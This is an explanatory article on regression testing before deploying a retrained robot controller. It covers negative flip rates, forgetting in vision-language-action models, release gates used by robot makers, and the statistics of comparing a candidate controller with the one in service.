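# Regression testing before deploying an updated robot controller

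## Why retraining a robot controller can break what used to work

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to find out whether it broke something that used to work. Software engineers have done this for decades, but it is harder for robots because more and more of the software that moves them is trained rather than written by programmers. A learned controller, also called a policy, is a model that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers train it on recorded examples or by trial and error. The largest are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction ("put the box on the lower shelf") and output movements. When engineers retrain a controller to add a skill or fix a fault, its behaviour can change in any task, including those they didn't mean to affect.

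Suppose a two-legged warehouse robot picks up boxes in aisles it shares with people. The version now in service, the incumbent, tends to drop soft plastic parcels, so the maker records good examples of parcel handling and trains a new version on them. This new version, proposed for release, is the candidate. Before deploying it, the maker wants to find any regressions, which are things the incumbent did acceptably that the candidate does worse. For example, the candidate may handle parcels well but set rigid boxes down crooked, or turn faster than before when somebody is standing behind it.

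To check for regressions, the maker reruns a set of test scenarios, called a regression suite, on every candidate. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, in simulation or on a real robot. A gate is a rule that blocks the release of any candidate that doesn't meet stated conditions. For example, under the gate in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), the candidate and the incumbent each run 30 fresh episodes, and the candidate passes only if its average score is within 10% of the incumbent's.

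Some conditions concern whether the robot does its job, and others whether it might hurt someone. The safety envelope is the set of limits on speed, force, distance, position and balance that the robot must stay within whatever its task. The margin of an episode is how far the robot was from breaking a limit at the worst moment. If the robot must keep 50 centimetres away from people and its closest approach was 60 centimetres, the margin was 10 centimetres.

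### No list of changes to read

When a programmer edits a hand-written controller, a colleague can compare the old and new code line by line. If the edit touches only the routine that closes the gripper, the colleague has some reason to think the robot still walks as it did before, and can focus the tests on the gripper.

Engineers can't tell how retraining changed a controller's behavior by reading its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence used in several of the experiments below, has about 2.7 billion of them. In the robot-arm experiments in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), every round of training could change them all. Subtracting the old numbers from the new ones gives billions of small shifts, and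 nobody knows how to translate these into "grips parcels more gently, turns faster near people". *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) describes the same obstacle with language models. It argues that engineers cannot divide these networks into parts with separate functions, and that this rules out unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for one piece of a program at a time.

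The maker of the warehouse robot cannot predict from a change in training which test results will change. Training on new parcel recordings, for example, might alter the robot's gait. The maker has to run the robot, or a simulation of it, to find out. Even then, the same test can end differently twice, because a box may land a centimetre to the left and many controllers use random numbers when choosing a movement. Some people therefore insist on a statistical comparison. For now, it is simpler to assume that every test is repeatable, though the average result can mislead even under that assumption.

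### Counting what got worse

Suppose the suite holds 1,000 scenarios. The incumbent passes 900 and the candidate passes 920. On the average alone, the update is an improvement of two percentage points. Laid out scenario by scenario, the results look like this:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Incumbent fails | 70 | 30 | 100 |
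| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The candidate repaired 70 old failures and introduced 50 new ones. Each of those 50 is a negative flip, a test case that the incumbent passed and the candidate fails. The negative flip rate is their share of the whole suite:

negative flip rate = (cases the incumbent passes and the candidate fails) ÷ (all cases) = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.

The change in the average is the share of repairs minus the share of negative flips, here 7% minus 5%, so it doesn't show how large either share is. With totals of 900 and 920, there could be anywhere from 0 negative flips (the candidate fixed 20 cases and broke none) to 80 (every one of the candidate's failures is new). A gate that requires only a higher average would pass all of these candidates.

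Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training*, after noticing that image classifiers with equal accuracy fail on different pictures. They compared two copies of one network design, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Both copies were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early design, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 still gave a negative flip rate of about 3%.

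Yan and colleagues also proposed judging a flip rate against the rate expected if the two versions failed independently, which is the incumbent's pass rate times the candidate's failure rate. In the warehouse example, that is 0.90 × 0.08, or 72 flips in 1,000. The actual 50 is 69% of that, so the candidate behaves only somewhat more like its predecessor than an unrelated controller with the same pass rate would. For their retrained image classifiers, the flip rate was about 30% of the expected rate. They also reduced flips by adding a training term that pulled the new network towards the old one's outputs, with extra weight on cases the old one had got right. On one benchmark, this cut the flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% while overall accuracy hardly changed.

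A year later Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Retraining a model with only the random seed changed broke 2% to 4% of cases on four language tasks. On one of these tasks, switching to a larger model raised accuracy by about a third of a percentage point and produced roughly eight times as many negative flips.

Gates based on flips are already in use. *AgentDevel* (2026) bases the release of language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, on counts of pass-to-fail and fail-to-pass cases. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a related check to the test harness, the software that feeds cases to a model and scores the answers. It reports that a gate requiring only that accuracy not fall would have accepted two harness revisions, one that changed the results of 11 tests and another that changed 214. Some of those changes may have been corrections,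 and one revision did repair a real fault, but such a gate accepts changes without anyone reviewing them.

The flip rate has two limitations for robots. It weights every case equally, so 50 crooked boxes count as much as 50 collisions. It also counts only changes between pass and fail. If the old controller cleared a person by 10 centimetres and the new one clears the same person by 1 centimetre, both pass and no flip is counted, even though the new controller is clearly worse.

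### How much a robot model can lose

A five per cent regression is modest compared with those in recent robot experiments. The usual way to update a large controller is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples. All the skills share one set of parameters, and fine-tuning adjusts those parameters only to reduce errors on the new examples. The robot can therefore lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shrivastava, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a household example in *SAMBAR*: a robot that washes dishes learns to clean an aquarium and forgets how to wash dishes, because nothing in the training objective protects that skill.

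Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, measured in simulation how learning new tasks affects old ones. They trained π0.5 on ten tasks for a two-armed robot until it succeeded in 90.8% of episodes, then fine-tuned it on two block-stacking tasks alone. It reached 93% success at stacking, but its success on the ten earlier tasks fell to 16.6%, and on six of them to zero. Handing over a microphone fell from 100% to zero, while putting an object on a plate, which is closer to stacking, still succeeded 60% of the time. They also tested a real robot, on which the model had never completed a grasp but had moved on towards the right container in a quarter of trials. After fine-tuning on only "pick up" examples, it no longer moved on to the container in any trial.

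An update aimed at known weak points can go wrong in the same way, and this case is more realistic for a maker who wants to fix dropped parcels. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) started with a model that did well on five of ten simulated tasks and badly on the other five. The researchers collected new demonstrations of the weak tasks, starting each one at a moment when the model seemed uncertain. Success on the five good tasks fell from 87.6% to 56.4% after fine-tuning on the new demonstrations alone, but rose to 95.6% when the old training data was mixed back in. These figures come from the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with the highest overall success. With longer training on new data alone, success on the good tasks collapsed further. More surprisingly, success on the weak tasks, which the new data was supposed to help, fell from 32% to 0.4% with new data alone. It rose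 to 49.2% with the old data included.

Fine-tuning a walking controller by trial and error can spoil the natural gait it learned earlier, according to *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation on two-legged robots. The dissertation develops a fine-tuning method meant to preserve that gait and tests it on slippery and uneven ground, including a whiteboard covered in olive oil.

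### Why another study found almost no forgetting

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to contradict all this. In it, Liu, Kim and colleagues trained two large models, π0 and GR00T N1.5, on sequences of ten simulated tasks. They measured how far success on each task dropped, on average, as the model learned later ones. GR00T's average drop was under three percentage points, and π0 improved slightly on its old tasks. Three small controllers with no earlier training lost between 13 and 25 points in the same test.

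The main reason for the disagreement is replay. While training the models on each new task, Liu and colleagues also kept training them on a stored sample of the old tasks' data, about a fifth of it in the main experiments. Without the sample, the same large models lost between 56 and 76 points, as much as in any of the studies that report catastrophic losses. Zhu and colleagues found much the same with π0.5 on real arms. They used five tasks, including stacking bowls and folding a towel, and scored each out of 100 with partial credit. Models trained on one task each averaged 86.9. A single model trained on the five tasks in turn ended at 31.4 without replay, while one trained with replay ended at 97.2. The two groups of studies therefore mostly agree on the measurements, although their titles suggest a larger disagreement.

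Larger models and earlier training reduce forgetting but do not eliminate it. Liu and colleagues found that large models needed less replay of old data. With only 2% of that data, large models lost 10 to 20 points, while small controllers lost 40 to 50. Comparisons of π0 with and without its earlier training suggested that this training, and not just the network's size, contributed to the advantage. π0 also recovered lost skills quickly, regaining its old peak with about a tenth of the original training or less. This makes the model easier to repair, but a deployed robot still lacks the skill until it is retrained.

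Broader earlier training may also help, but the evidence for this is less clear. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on one new task without replay, success on old tasks stayed between 81% and 93% if the model had first learned 117 tasks, and dropped to between 23% and 56% if it had first learned 32. They attribute the difference to breadth, but the model trained on 32 tasks also went through ten to twenty times as many fine-tuning steps, on smaller batches, and the longer training could account for much of the drop.

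Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulated benchmarks overstate how well the models perform, for three reasons. The tasks in a benchmark resemble one another, so learning one disturbs the others less than it would in a real workplace. Some of the benchmark material may have been in the models' original training data. And earlier studies scaled the robot's movements using statistics from the entire task sequence, including tasks the model had not yet been trained on, which no maker could do in practice. These are good reasons for caution about the near-zero figures, although the results with replay on a real arm were just as good as those in simulation.

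One remedy for the warehouse robot is to mix the old data back into training, which works well where that data exists. A company that builds on somebody else's pretrained model often does not have it. Garg and colleagues instead recorded the old model's attempts at its old tasks and added those to the training data. The retrained model succeeded 70.6% of the time on the ten earlier tasks, compared with 85.6% with the real old data and 16.6% with neither. Results also depend on which tasks the replayed data covers. When Karli and Fitzgerald replayed old data only for the tasks they were trying to improve, success on the other tasks fell from 87.6% to 83.6%, whereas replaying data for all ten tasks raised it to 90%.

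A good result with replay does not settle whether an update is safe to release either. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the π0 experiment with replay and again found near-zero forgetting on the standard test scenes. They then changed the scenes, varying for example the lighting, the camera angle, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. Just after learning each task, the model succeeded in a fair share of the altered scenes, though less often than in the standard ones. As it learned more tasks, its success rate in altered scenes fell by an average of 40 to 48 points on three of the four groups of tasks and 16 on the hardest, often to near zero after only one or two further tasks. The experiment covers one model and one training run, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Even so, a gate could miss this kind of loss.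 A suite recorded under one set of warehouse lights could show no negative flips even though the candidate can no longer find a box when a lamp fails.

### Five views of what should carry the burden

Engineers and safety specialists disagree about how to protect people who work beside a robot with a retrained controller. Some would require every candidate to pass a fixed test suite before release. Others consider single passes and failures too noisy, and would compare the candidate statistically with the existing controller over many episodes. Those who doubt that any amount of testing can show a learned controller is safe would rely on a safety layer, a separate component that checks the controller's commands and can change or stop them, whichever version is running. Supporters of staged release would give the candidate to a few robots first, watch for behavioural drift (a change in how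 a robot behaves over time, through updates, wear or a changed environment), and return to the existing controller if the candidate does worse. Still others treat release as a judgement in which reviewers weigh all the evidence and no single test decides.

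## The view that a fixed test suite should block release

Before training a candidate, the maker of the warehouse robot could list what every version must be able to do, and refuse to release any version that fails. Kim (2026) notes in *ROBOGATE* that hard pass/fail checks of this kind are standard in software engineering but have no established equivalent in robotics.

The best argument for making release depend on a fixed test suite is that the suite can catch known faults that retraining brings back. Suppose the robot once backed into a worker while turning with a wide box, and the maker fixed the fault. If the robot backs into somebody else a year later because retraining brought the fault back, the maker can't claim it was unforeseeable. It knew about the fault and could have tested the new version with the scenario that reproduced it.

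A written threshold also helps when people are in a hurry. Suppose customers are waiting for better parcel handling, and the candidate controller sets down four of 200 boxes crooked. The people at the release meeting will easily find reasons to accept four. If they agreed on a limit of two before anyone knew the result, somebody has to overrule it openly and sign for it. The limit of two may be arbitrary, but one chosen by people who have seen the result and want to ship is hardly less so.

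Fixed tests also let the maker compare versions. If the maker tests one version in wide aisles and the next in narrow ones, it can learn little from the two success rates about which version is better. It can count negative flips only by running both versions on the same scenarios.

This view holds only that a candidate controller that fails the suite isn't ready for release, which is much easier to defend than the claim that one that passes is safe.

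Some makers of legged robots seem to organise their tests by function. DCVC's *Senior QA Test Engineer* advertises a job at Agility Robotics that requires structured tests of locomotion, perception, manipulation and decision-making, though a job advertisement is only evidence of what a company wants to do. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* lists evaluation on a suite of tasks as the last of four steps in building a controller for its humanoid robot.

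### Walking

To test a legged robot's locomotion, engineers vary the slope, step height and slipperiness of the floor. They also push the robot from the side and load it with weights. They count falls and measure how far each foot slides after landing and how hard the motors work. Slips and motor load can get worse long before the robot falls.

Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes the release tests for Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories and mines. Spot's earlier controller worked out dozens of possible step patterns in under a millisecond and picked the one with the highest score. Changing the scoring to prevent one kind of fall could make the robot perform worse in other situations. The company therefore trained a policy by trial and error, in more than a million simulations, to take over the part that was hardest to program by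 hand.

Before shipping the policy, Boston Dynamics ran it through simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one series, engineers lowered the floor's friction to find the slipperiest surface the robot could cross reliably. A series like this is more informative than a single test. Suppose the existing controller can handle a friction coefficient (a measure of grip) as low as 0.2, and the new one only 0.3 or higher. Both would pass a single test at 0.4, so that test would not reveal the decline. The company also checked that the policy did better in the scenarios it was meant to improve and no worse in hundreds of others that the existing controller already handled well.

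The policy then ran on a fleet of test robots that walk day and night, indoors and outdoors, for a total of over 2,000 hours a week. Spot's earlier controller had averaged hundreds of hours between falls. If the robots fell once every 400 hours, the fleet would record about five falls a week. Testers could then tell within a few weeks if a candidate controller fell twice as often, but they would have too few falls to tell which kind of floor was causing them, which is easier to find out with simulated scenarios.

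Boston Dynamics says simulation results had to meet its standards before the policy reached real robots, but it doesn't say what those standards were. For the warehouse robot, a reasonable rule would block an updated controller if the robot falls in a scenario it completes with the current one, if it needs more grip or a gentler slope than before, or if the update pushes the motors past their rated limits.

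### Handling objects

Tests of gripping and placing mostly vary the object. In ROBOGATE, Kim varies its weight from 50 grams to 2 kilograms and its size from 2 to 12 centimetres, along with its shape, friction, balance and position. Kim also places up to five obstacles nearby and changes the lighting, camera angle and table surface. The robot succeeds if it puts the object down within 3 centimetres of the target. Otherwise, Kim records whether it missed the object, dropped it, hit something or ran out of time.

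Testers need to vary some of these conditions together. Kim ran 20,000 simulated attempts with a hand-written controller on a Franka Panda, a common research arm, and fitted an equation to the results. According to the equation, the arm succeeds half the time at a friction coefficient of 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object (the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't follow from the equation). A suite that tested only heavy objects with good grip and light, slippery ones could therefore miss heavy, slippery objects, which are the most likely to fall. Kim also devoted half of the attempts to conditions in which the arm succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. This makes sense for regression testing too, since a scenario that every version passes easily rarely reveals a difference between them.

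ROBOGATE's gate has five conditions. The right-hand column works out what they allow in its standard suite of 68 scenarios.

| Measure | Condition | In 68 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Successful grasps | at least 92% | at least 63 |
| Collisions | none | 0 |
| Drops | at most 3% | at most 2 |
| Missed grasps | at most 1.2 times the baseline rate | depends on the baseline |
| Average time per episode | at most 1.1 times the baseline | depends on the baseline |

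A controller must meet all five requirements because, in a blended score, speed can make up for never doing the task. Kim calculates such a score, out of 100, alongside the gate. One model, fine-tuned on data from a different simulator, scored 49 without grasping a single object in 68 scenarios, because it finished quickly and hit nothing.

If a maker compares each candidate with the version before it, performance can slip gradually. Five updates in a row can each add 10% to the time per box and still pass, leaving the robot taking 61% longer per box. A fixed condition such as the 92% rule would accept a candidate that succeeds 93% of the time even if the incumbent managed 99%. A regression gate therefore needs both a fixed minimum and a comparison with the incumbent.

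Kim works for AgentAI, a company in Seoul, and lists a contact address in ROBOGATE's name. The software is open-source, but Kim has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that makers need a dedicated validation layer. The five thresholds are more useful as a worked example than as an industry norm.

### Seeing people and obstacles

Perception tests vary the lighting, block the camera's view of objects (occlusion), and simulate sensor faults such as a dead camera or a noisy distance reading. Testers count the people and obstacles the robot misses and measure how long it takes to detect the others. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about a metre in 0.7 seconds, so a correct detection can still come too late.

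The chip maker NVIDIA publishes unusually detailed guidance on such tests for its Halos Outside-In Safety system. The system relies on fixed cameras around a building because NVIDIA expects walls, loads and passing vehicles to block a robot's own sensors. NVIDIA's main example is a loading dock, where a component called the Safety Core controls when an autonomous forklift may enter a trailer. According to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, the decision software can slow or stop a vehicle, or switch a safety function on or off.

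NVIDIA's *Interpreting the Report* says that the median delay in detecting a person who enters the work zone is normally 600 to 800 milliseconds, and that a healthy system detects at least 95% of entries. It also tells users to read the results for people and forklifts separately, because a combined figure can hide poor detection of forklifts.

The release tests for the warehouse robot should be strictest about detecting people. They should block an updated controller that misses a person the current one detected, or that detects people later, whatever its average score. A robot with a dead camera can't be expected to see well, so tests of sensor faults should instead require it to slow down or stop.

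### Testing the whole robot

A candidate can pass all these tests and still fail when it has to use the tested skills together. Suppose retraining on parcels has taught the warehouse robot to carry boxes ten centimetres higher. It grips and walks well and recognises people in every test image, but when it walks with a tall box, the box blocks the lower half of the camera's view. Catching this before release requires a test in which the robot walks, carries and looks for people at the same time.

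NVIDIA built a regression tool for its safety system to address a similar problem. According to the tool's *Overview*, no single perception result can prove that the whole response was correct and on time. *Closed-Loop Testing*, which still labels the tool a preview, says the production software runs unchanged against a simulated warehouse, forklift and workers. Because the simulation contains the true position of every person and forklift, the tool can calculate 30 times a second whether the safety alarm should be active and compare the result with the Safety Core's decision.

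The five scenarios in NVIDIA's *Test Scenarios* use the same building, cameras and forklift controls, and differ only in how the simulated people move. In one, a person stays inside the work zone throughout. In another, someone stands on its edge, where a system could easily switch back and forth between two decisions. Each scenario produces the same test every time, so a maker can use the results to block a change.

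The tool divides each recording into clips, one for each time the forklift crosses into or out of the trailer. A clip passes if the Safety Core's decision was right in at least 95% of frames. A one-minute clip can therefore pass with three seconds of wrong decisions, and the alarm could have been silent for all three with a person in the work zone. For this reason, NVIDIA also reports missed alarms and false alarms separately. It advises that the alarm be active in at least 95% of the frames that call for it and silent in at least 90% of the others. It also allows at most one second for switching the alarm on and five seconds for switching it off. NVIDIA describes these figures as guidance for interpreting a run, not as acceptance criteria, so a maker who wants test results to block release must set its own criteria.

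The documentation also shows how a suite can hide a fault. The Safety Core has a known bug that makes its internal count drift on long runs, which can wrongly silence the alarm. Under NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*, users restart the software between scenarios so that the error doesn't carry over into the next result. This keeps the tests repeatable, but the software at a loading dock may run for a whole shift without a restart, and the longest of the five scenarios, which is meant to expose drift, lasts 20 minutes. A maker who restarts the software between tests should also have one test that runs for as long as the robot does in service.

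### How ANYbotics tests its inspection robot

The most detailed of these accounts comes from ANYbotics, a Swiss company whose four-legged robot, ANYmal, inspects industrial plants. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes how university researchers and the company tested the software that steers ANYmal around obstacles. Two of the paper's authors work for ANYbotics. The lead researcher's dissertation, *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), also covers the later work.

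The researchers generated most of their tests automatically. They began with five simple scenes, called seeds, in which the robot had to walk ten metres past two boxes side by side, past two offset boxes, past two cylinders, through a narrow corridor or through an L-shaped corridor. A program called Surrealist then moved, resized or rotated an obstacle, ran the simulation, and measured how close the robot came to hitting something. It repeated this, favouring changes that brought the robot closer, to search for scenes in which the robot was likely to fail.

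In each run, the robot reached its goal without a collision, ran out of time, or came to a safety stop, meaning its safety layer halted it because it was about to hit something.

In a three-month pilot, the researchers generated 429 tests against an experimental navigation algorithm. The algorithm did badly in gaps narrower than 1.5 metres, where it went too close to an obstacle and triggered a safety stop, or failed to enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time. The researchers then ran a newer algorithm on the same tests, and afterwards generated 422 new tests against it. The last column below is what remains after subtracting successes and safety stops, so it should consist of timeouts.

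| Algorithm | Tests | Success | Safety stops | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 429 generated against the older | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| Newer | the same 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| Newer | 422 generated against the newer | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

The jump from 40.3% to 71.2% somewhat exaggerates the improvement. Surrealist had searched for scenes that were hard for the older algorithm, so an algorithm with different weaknesses would have had an advantage even if it was no better overall. Comparing each algorithm on the tests generated against it is fairer, and still shows an improvement, from 40.3% to 68.3%. The pilot didn't run the older algorithm on the 422 newer tests, which would also have been useful.

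The newer algorithm also kept further from obstacles in some scenes, passing one corner at 10 centimetres where the older one had come within 3. But the share of runs that ended in neither success nor a safety stop rose from 17.5% to 21.1%. For an inspection robot, a timeout is better than a near-collision, though a customer might still complain. The totals also don't determine the negative flip rate, which could be anywhere from zero to 28.8%.

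ANYbotics then used the tool in its own work for six months. A senior engineer who hadn't taken part in the pilot led this phase. The team generated a test suite against the released version of its navigation software, using three of the five seeds, and reran it on four candidates for the next release. Engineers testing the released version in the field found two new kinds of failure, and the developers asked for simulated tests aimed at them.

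The results from these six months are confidential, so the public evidence that the suite helped is a survey of eight engineers. All eight picked regression testing as a valuable use of the tool, more than picked any other use. All eight also rated it effective at finding failures they hadn't known about. One wrote that they "would not release" new navigation algorithms without testing them in Surrealist, and MazraehKhatiri reports that the team adopted the tool as an essential gate before release.

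The survey only moderately supports calling the test suite a release gate. Four of the eight respondents picked release validation as a valuable use, and five knew the tool only from presentations and discussions. The published accounts describe testing new algorithms before release but give no score below which ANYbotics would hold one back. Some of the engineers asked for confidence intervals on the success rates, and one said that further real-world tests would still be necessary. Their doubts about the simulation were mainly about perception, because the simulated sensors had too little noise and real industrial obstacles are rarely neat boxes and cylinders.

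### Why ANYbotics keeps two scores

A run of 400 tests took more than four hours, which was too slow for engineers who wanted to check each new model right after training. The researchers moved the tests to Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many robots at once on a graphics processor. There, 400 tests took less than ten minutes on one laptop, although this simulation leaves out much of the robot's other software. Promising models still go on to the slower simulator, which includes the full software, and then to real robots.

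With the extra speed, the team could run each scenario several times, which helps because a single run can miss a failure. In earlier work on drones, MazraehKhatiri found a scene in which the drone crashed in 25% of repeated runs and came within its safety distance of an obstacle in 84%.

ANYbotics now records two scores for each model, an average (such as the share of all runs that end in a collision) and the share of scenarios in which the robot collided at least once. MazraehKhatiri keeps the second score because an average can dilute rare but serious failures.

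For example, suppose two candidates each run 400 scenarios ten times, for 4,000 runs per candidate. The first collides every time in four scenarios and never in the others. The second collides once in each of 40 scenarios. Both have 40 collisions, an average collision rate of 1%, but the share of scenarios with at least one collision is 1% for the first candidate and 10% for the second. The engineers have four scenarios to investigate for the first candidate, while the second has an occasional problem in a tenth of the suite that they may struggle even to reproduce.

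The share of scenarios with at least one collision also depends on how many times the team runs each one. If a robot has a 1% chance of colliding in any run, the expected share is about 10% with ten runs per scenario (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 40% with fifty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), though the robot is no more dangerous. A release gate that uses this score has to fix the number of runs as well as the scenarios.

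### Tuning to the suite

The most common objection to a fixed suite is that teams learn to pass it without making the robot better. This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a controller, all of which would succeed 90% of the time in the long run, and tests each once on the same 100 scenarios. The best of the 20 should score about 95% by luck alone. If the team releases that version and reports its score, the score will overstate the controller's long-run success rate by about five percentage points.

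A controller can also memorise the test scenes if they closely resemble its training data. Kim cites the LIBERO-PRO study, in which models' success rates fell from more than 90% on a popular benchmark to nearly zero when the testers moved objects or reworded the instructions. LIBERO-PRO attributes the drop to memorised movements and layouts.

One remedy is for a separate team to keep some scenarios hidden from the developers and report only whether a candidate passed. Each result still reveals a little about the hidden scenarios, since developers can keep submitting new versions until one passes, so the team has to replace them now and then. It makes sense to include altered versions of the standard scenes, with different lighting or wording, because the model tested by Ruiz and colleagues did badly on these.

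Another remedy is to generate new tests for every candidate, as the ANYbotics pilot did with its 422 tests. Developers can't tune a controller to tests that don't exist yet. But a generator may produce many tests that expose nearly the same failure. MazraehKhatiri helped set up an international competition for programs that generate drone tests, which has attracted 11 entries. In its second year, the organisers limited each entry to 20 tests and added a separate score for how much the tests differed. New tests also make it harder to compare versions, unless the maker runs the deployed controller on them too. A maker can keep one part of the suite unchanged for years and replace another part with each release.

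Failures in the field are the best source of new tests because they are known to be realistic. When a Spot robot falls and engineers can reproduce the fall in simulation, Boston Dynamics adds it to either the training set or the evaluation set. If the same scene went into both, a pass might show only that the robot had learned that one scene. It would be better to train on some variations of the fall and test on others. Three of the eight ANYbotics engineers rated the effort of turning a real failure into a simulated scene as high.

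In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026) makes the more basic objection that listing test cases fails for robots that learn by trial and error as they work, because their possible behaviours are too many and keep changing. He would replace the list with very large numbers of randomly varied simulations, deliberate attempts to make the robot fail, and formal guarantees about what it must never do. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI writing in a personal capacity, thinks structured test suites work reasonably well for robots that imitate recorded demonstrations, provided testers also try situations outside the training data.

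No fixed test suite can cover everything the robot might do, which is a strong reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason to release a candidate that fails. If the new version backs into a simulated worker in a scene where the old one stopped, the maker has found a regression, however many other scenes remain untested.

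## The view that a candidate must be compared statistically with the version in service

Supporters of a statistical comparison think that a single pass or failure is weak evidence, because the same controller can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, reran 100 simulated episodes with the same controller, starting scenes and random seed. The total number of successes was the same both times, but 22 of the episodes ended differently. Eleven must have changed from success to failure and eleven from failure to success, so a regression suite would have reported eleven negative flips even though the controller was the same.

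On this view, a gate has two error rates: how often it blocks a candidate that is no worse than the version in service, and how often it misses a real regression. A maker who doesn't know these rates can't tell how much to trust a pass. A pass is weak evidence if the gate misses half of all serious regressions, and developers soon learn to overrule a gate that keeps blocking harmless updates.

### What 30 episodes can show

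Suppose the warehouse robot's current controller sets boxes down correctly 90% of the time in the long run, and the candidate is exactly as good. Each version gets 30 episodes, and the gate blocks the candidate if it has at least three fewer successes than the current one. This rule is close to the one in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*.

Each version averages 27 successes, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(30 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 1.6. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(2.7 + 2.7), or about 2.3, so a gap of three is nothing unusual. The exact chance of a block comes from adding up all the ways it can happen:

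chance of a block = sum over k of P(incumbent succeeds k times) × P(candidate succeeds at most k − 3 times)

When both versions have a true success rate of 90%, the chance of a false block is 13.7%. If the robot has 20 independent tasks and the gate checks each one this way, the chance of no false block is (1 − 0.137)²⁰, or about 5%, so the gate blocks an equally good candidate about 95% of the time. If the candidate's true success rate on one task has fallen to 80%, which means twice as many crooked boxes as before, the chance of a block on that task is 57%, so the gate misses the drop 43% of the time.

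| Episodes per version | Gate blocks at | Blocks an identical version | Catches a fall from 90% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 fewer successes | 14% | 57% |
| 30 | 5 fewer successes | 3% | 29% |
| 200 | 10 fewer successes | 6% | 93% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the maker needs to run more episodes or reduce the noise in each comparison.

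### Comparing the incumbent with itself

Chance also produces negative flips. If a controller passes a scenario with probability 0.9, the probability that it passes and an identical copy fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A suite of 1,000 such scenarios would show about 90 negative flips between two identical versions, and about 90 repairs.

The candidate in the earlier example had 50 negative flips in 1,000 scenarios. If every result is repeatable, all 50 are regressions, but if each scenario has a 90% chance of passing on any run, an unchanged controller would produce more than 50 on average. The maker can check which case is closer by running the incumbent through the suite twice and counting the negative flips between the two runs.

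Researchers who test language models can often avoid this problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, a 2026 paper, uses settings that make the answers reproducible, so each flip reflects a difference between the models. Yu's rerun suggests that fixing the random seed doesn't make a robot simulation reproducible. The same seed produced the same starting scene but often a different outcome.

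Repeating each scenario helps to separate regressions from noise. A scenario that the version in service passes half the time will go from pass to fail in a quarter of comparisons with an identical version, but one that it passes 99% of the time will do so in only 1%, so a new failure in the second scenario deserves far more attention. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* applies a similar idea by running each test under several fixed configurations. Of the 11 tests that changed in one of its harness revisions, eight went from right in every configuration to wrong in every configuration, or the reverse, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

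### Using the same starting conditions

Some boxes are harder to place than others, so a paired test gives both versions the same box in the same position. Only the pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails count as evidence of a difference. If the versions are equally good, each should succeed in about half of those pairs.

McNemar's test works out how surprising an uneven split would be. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares two ways of computing a robot controller's movements, gives the exact formula for small numbers. If the versions disagree on n pairs, and the one with fewer wins has m of them, then

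p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good versions, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Suppose the incumbent wins five pairs and the candidate one. Then p = 2 × (1 + 6) ÷ 64, or 0.22, which is weak evidence. Even five wins to none gives 0.06. For the earlier suite, with its 50 negative flips and 70 repairs, the version of the test for larger numbers gives about 0.08, so the candidate's two-point improvement might be luck.

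Testing a candidate and its predecessor on the same scenes can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed to compare them. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained a simulated robot arm over several rounds and compared each candidate with its predecessor on the same 200 newly drawn scenes. At a success rate near 60%, the difference between two separate samples of that size would have a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and some of that variation presumably came from real changes in training. Without pairing, the same precision would have taken about twice as many episodes.

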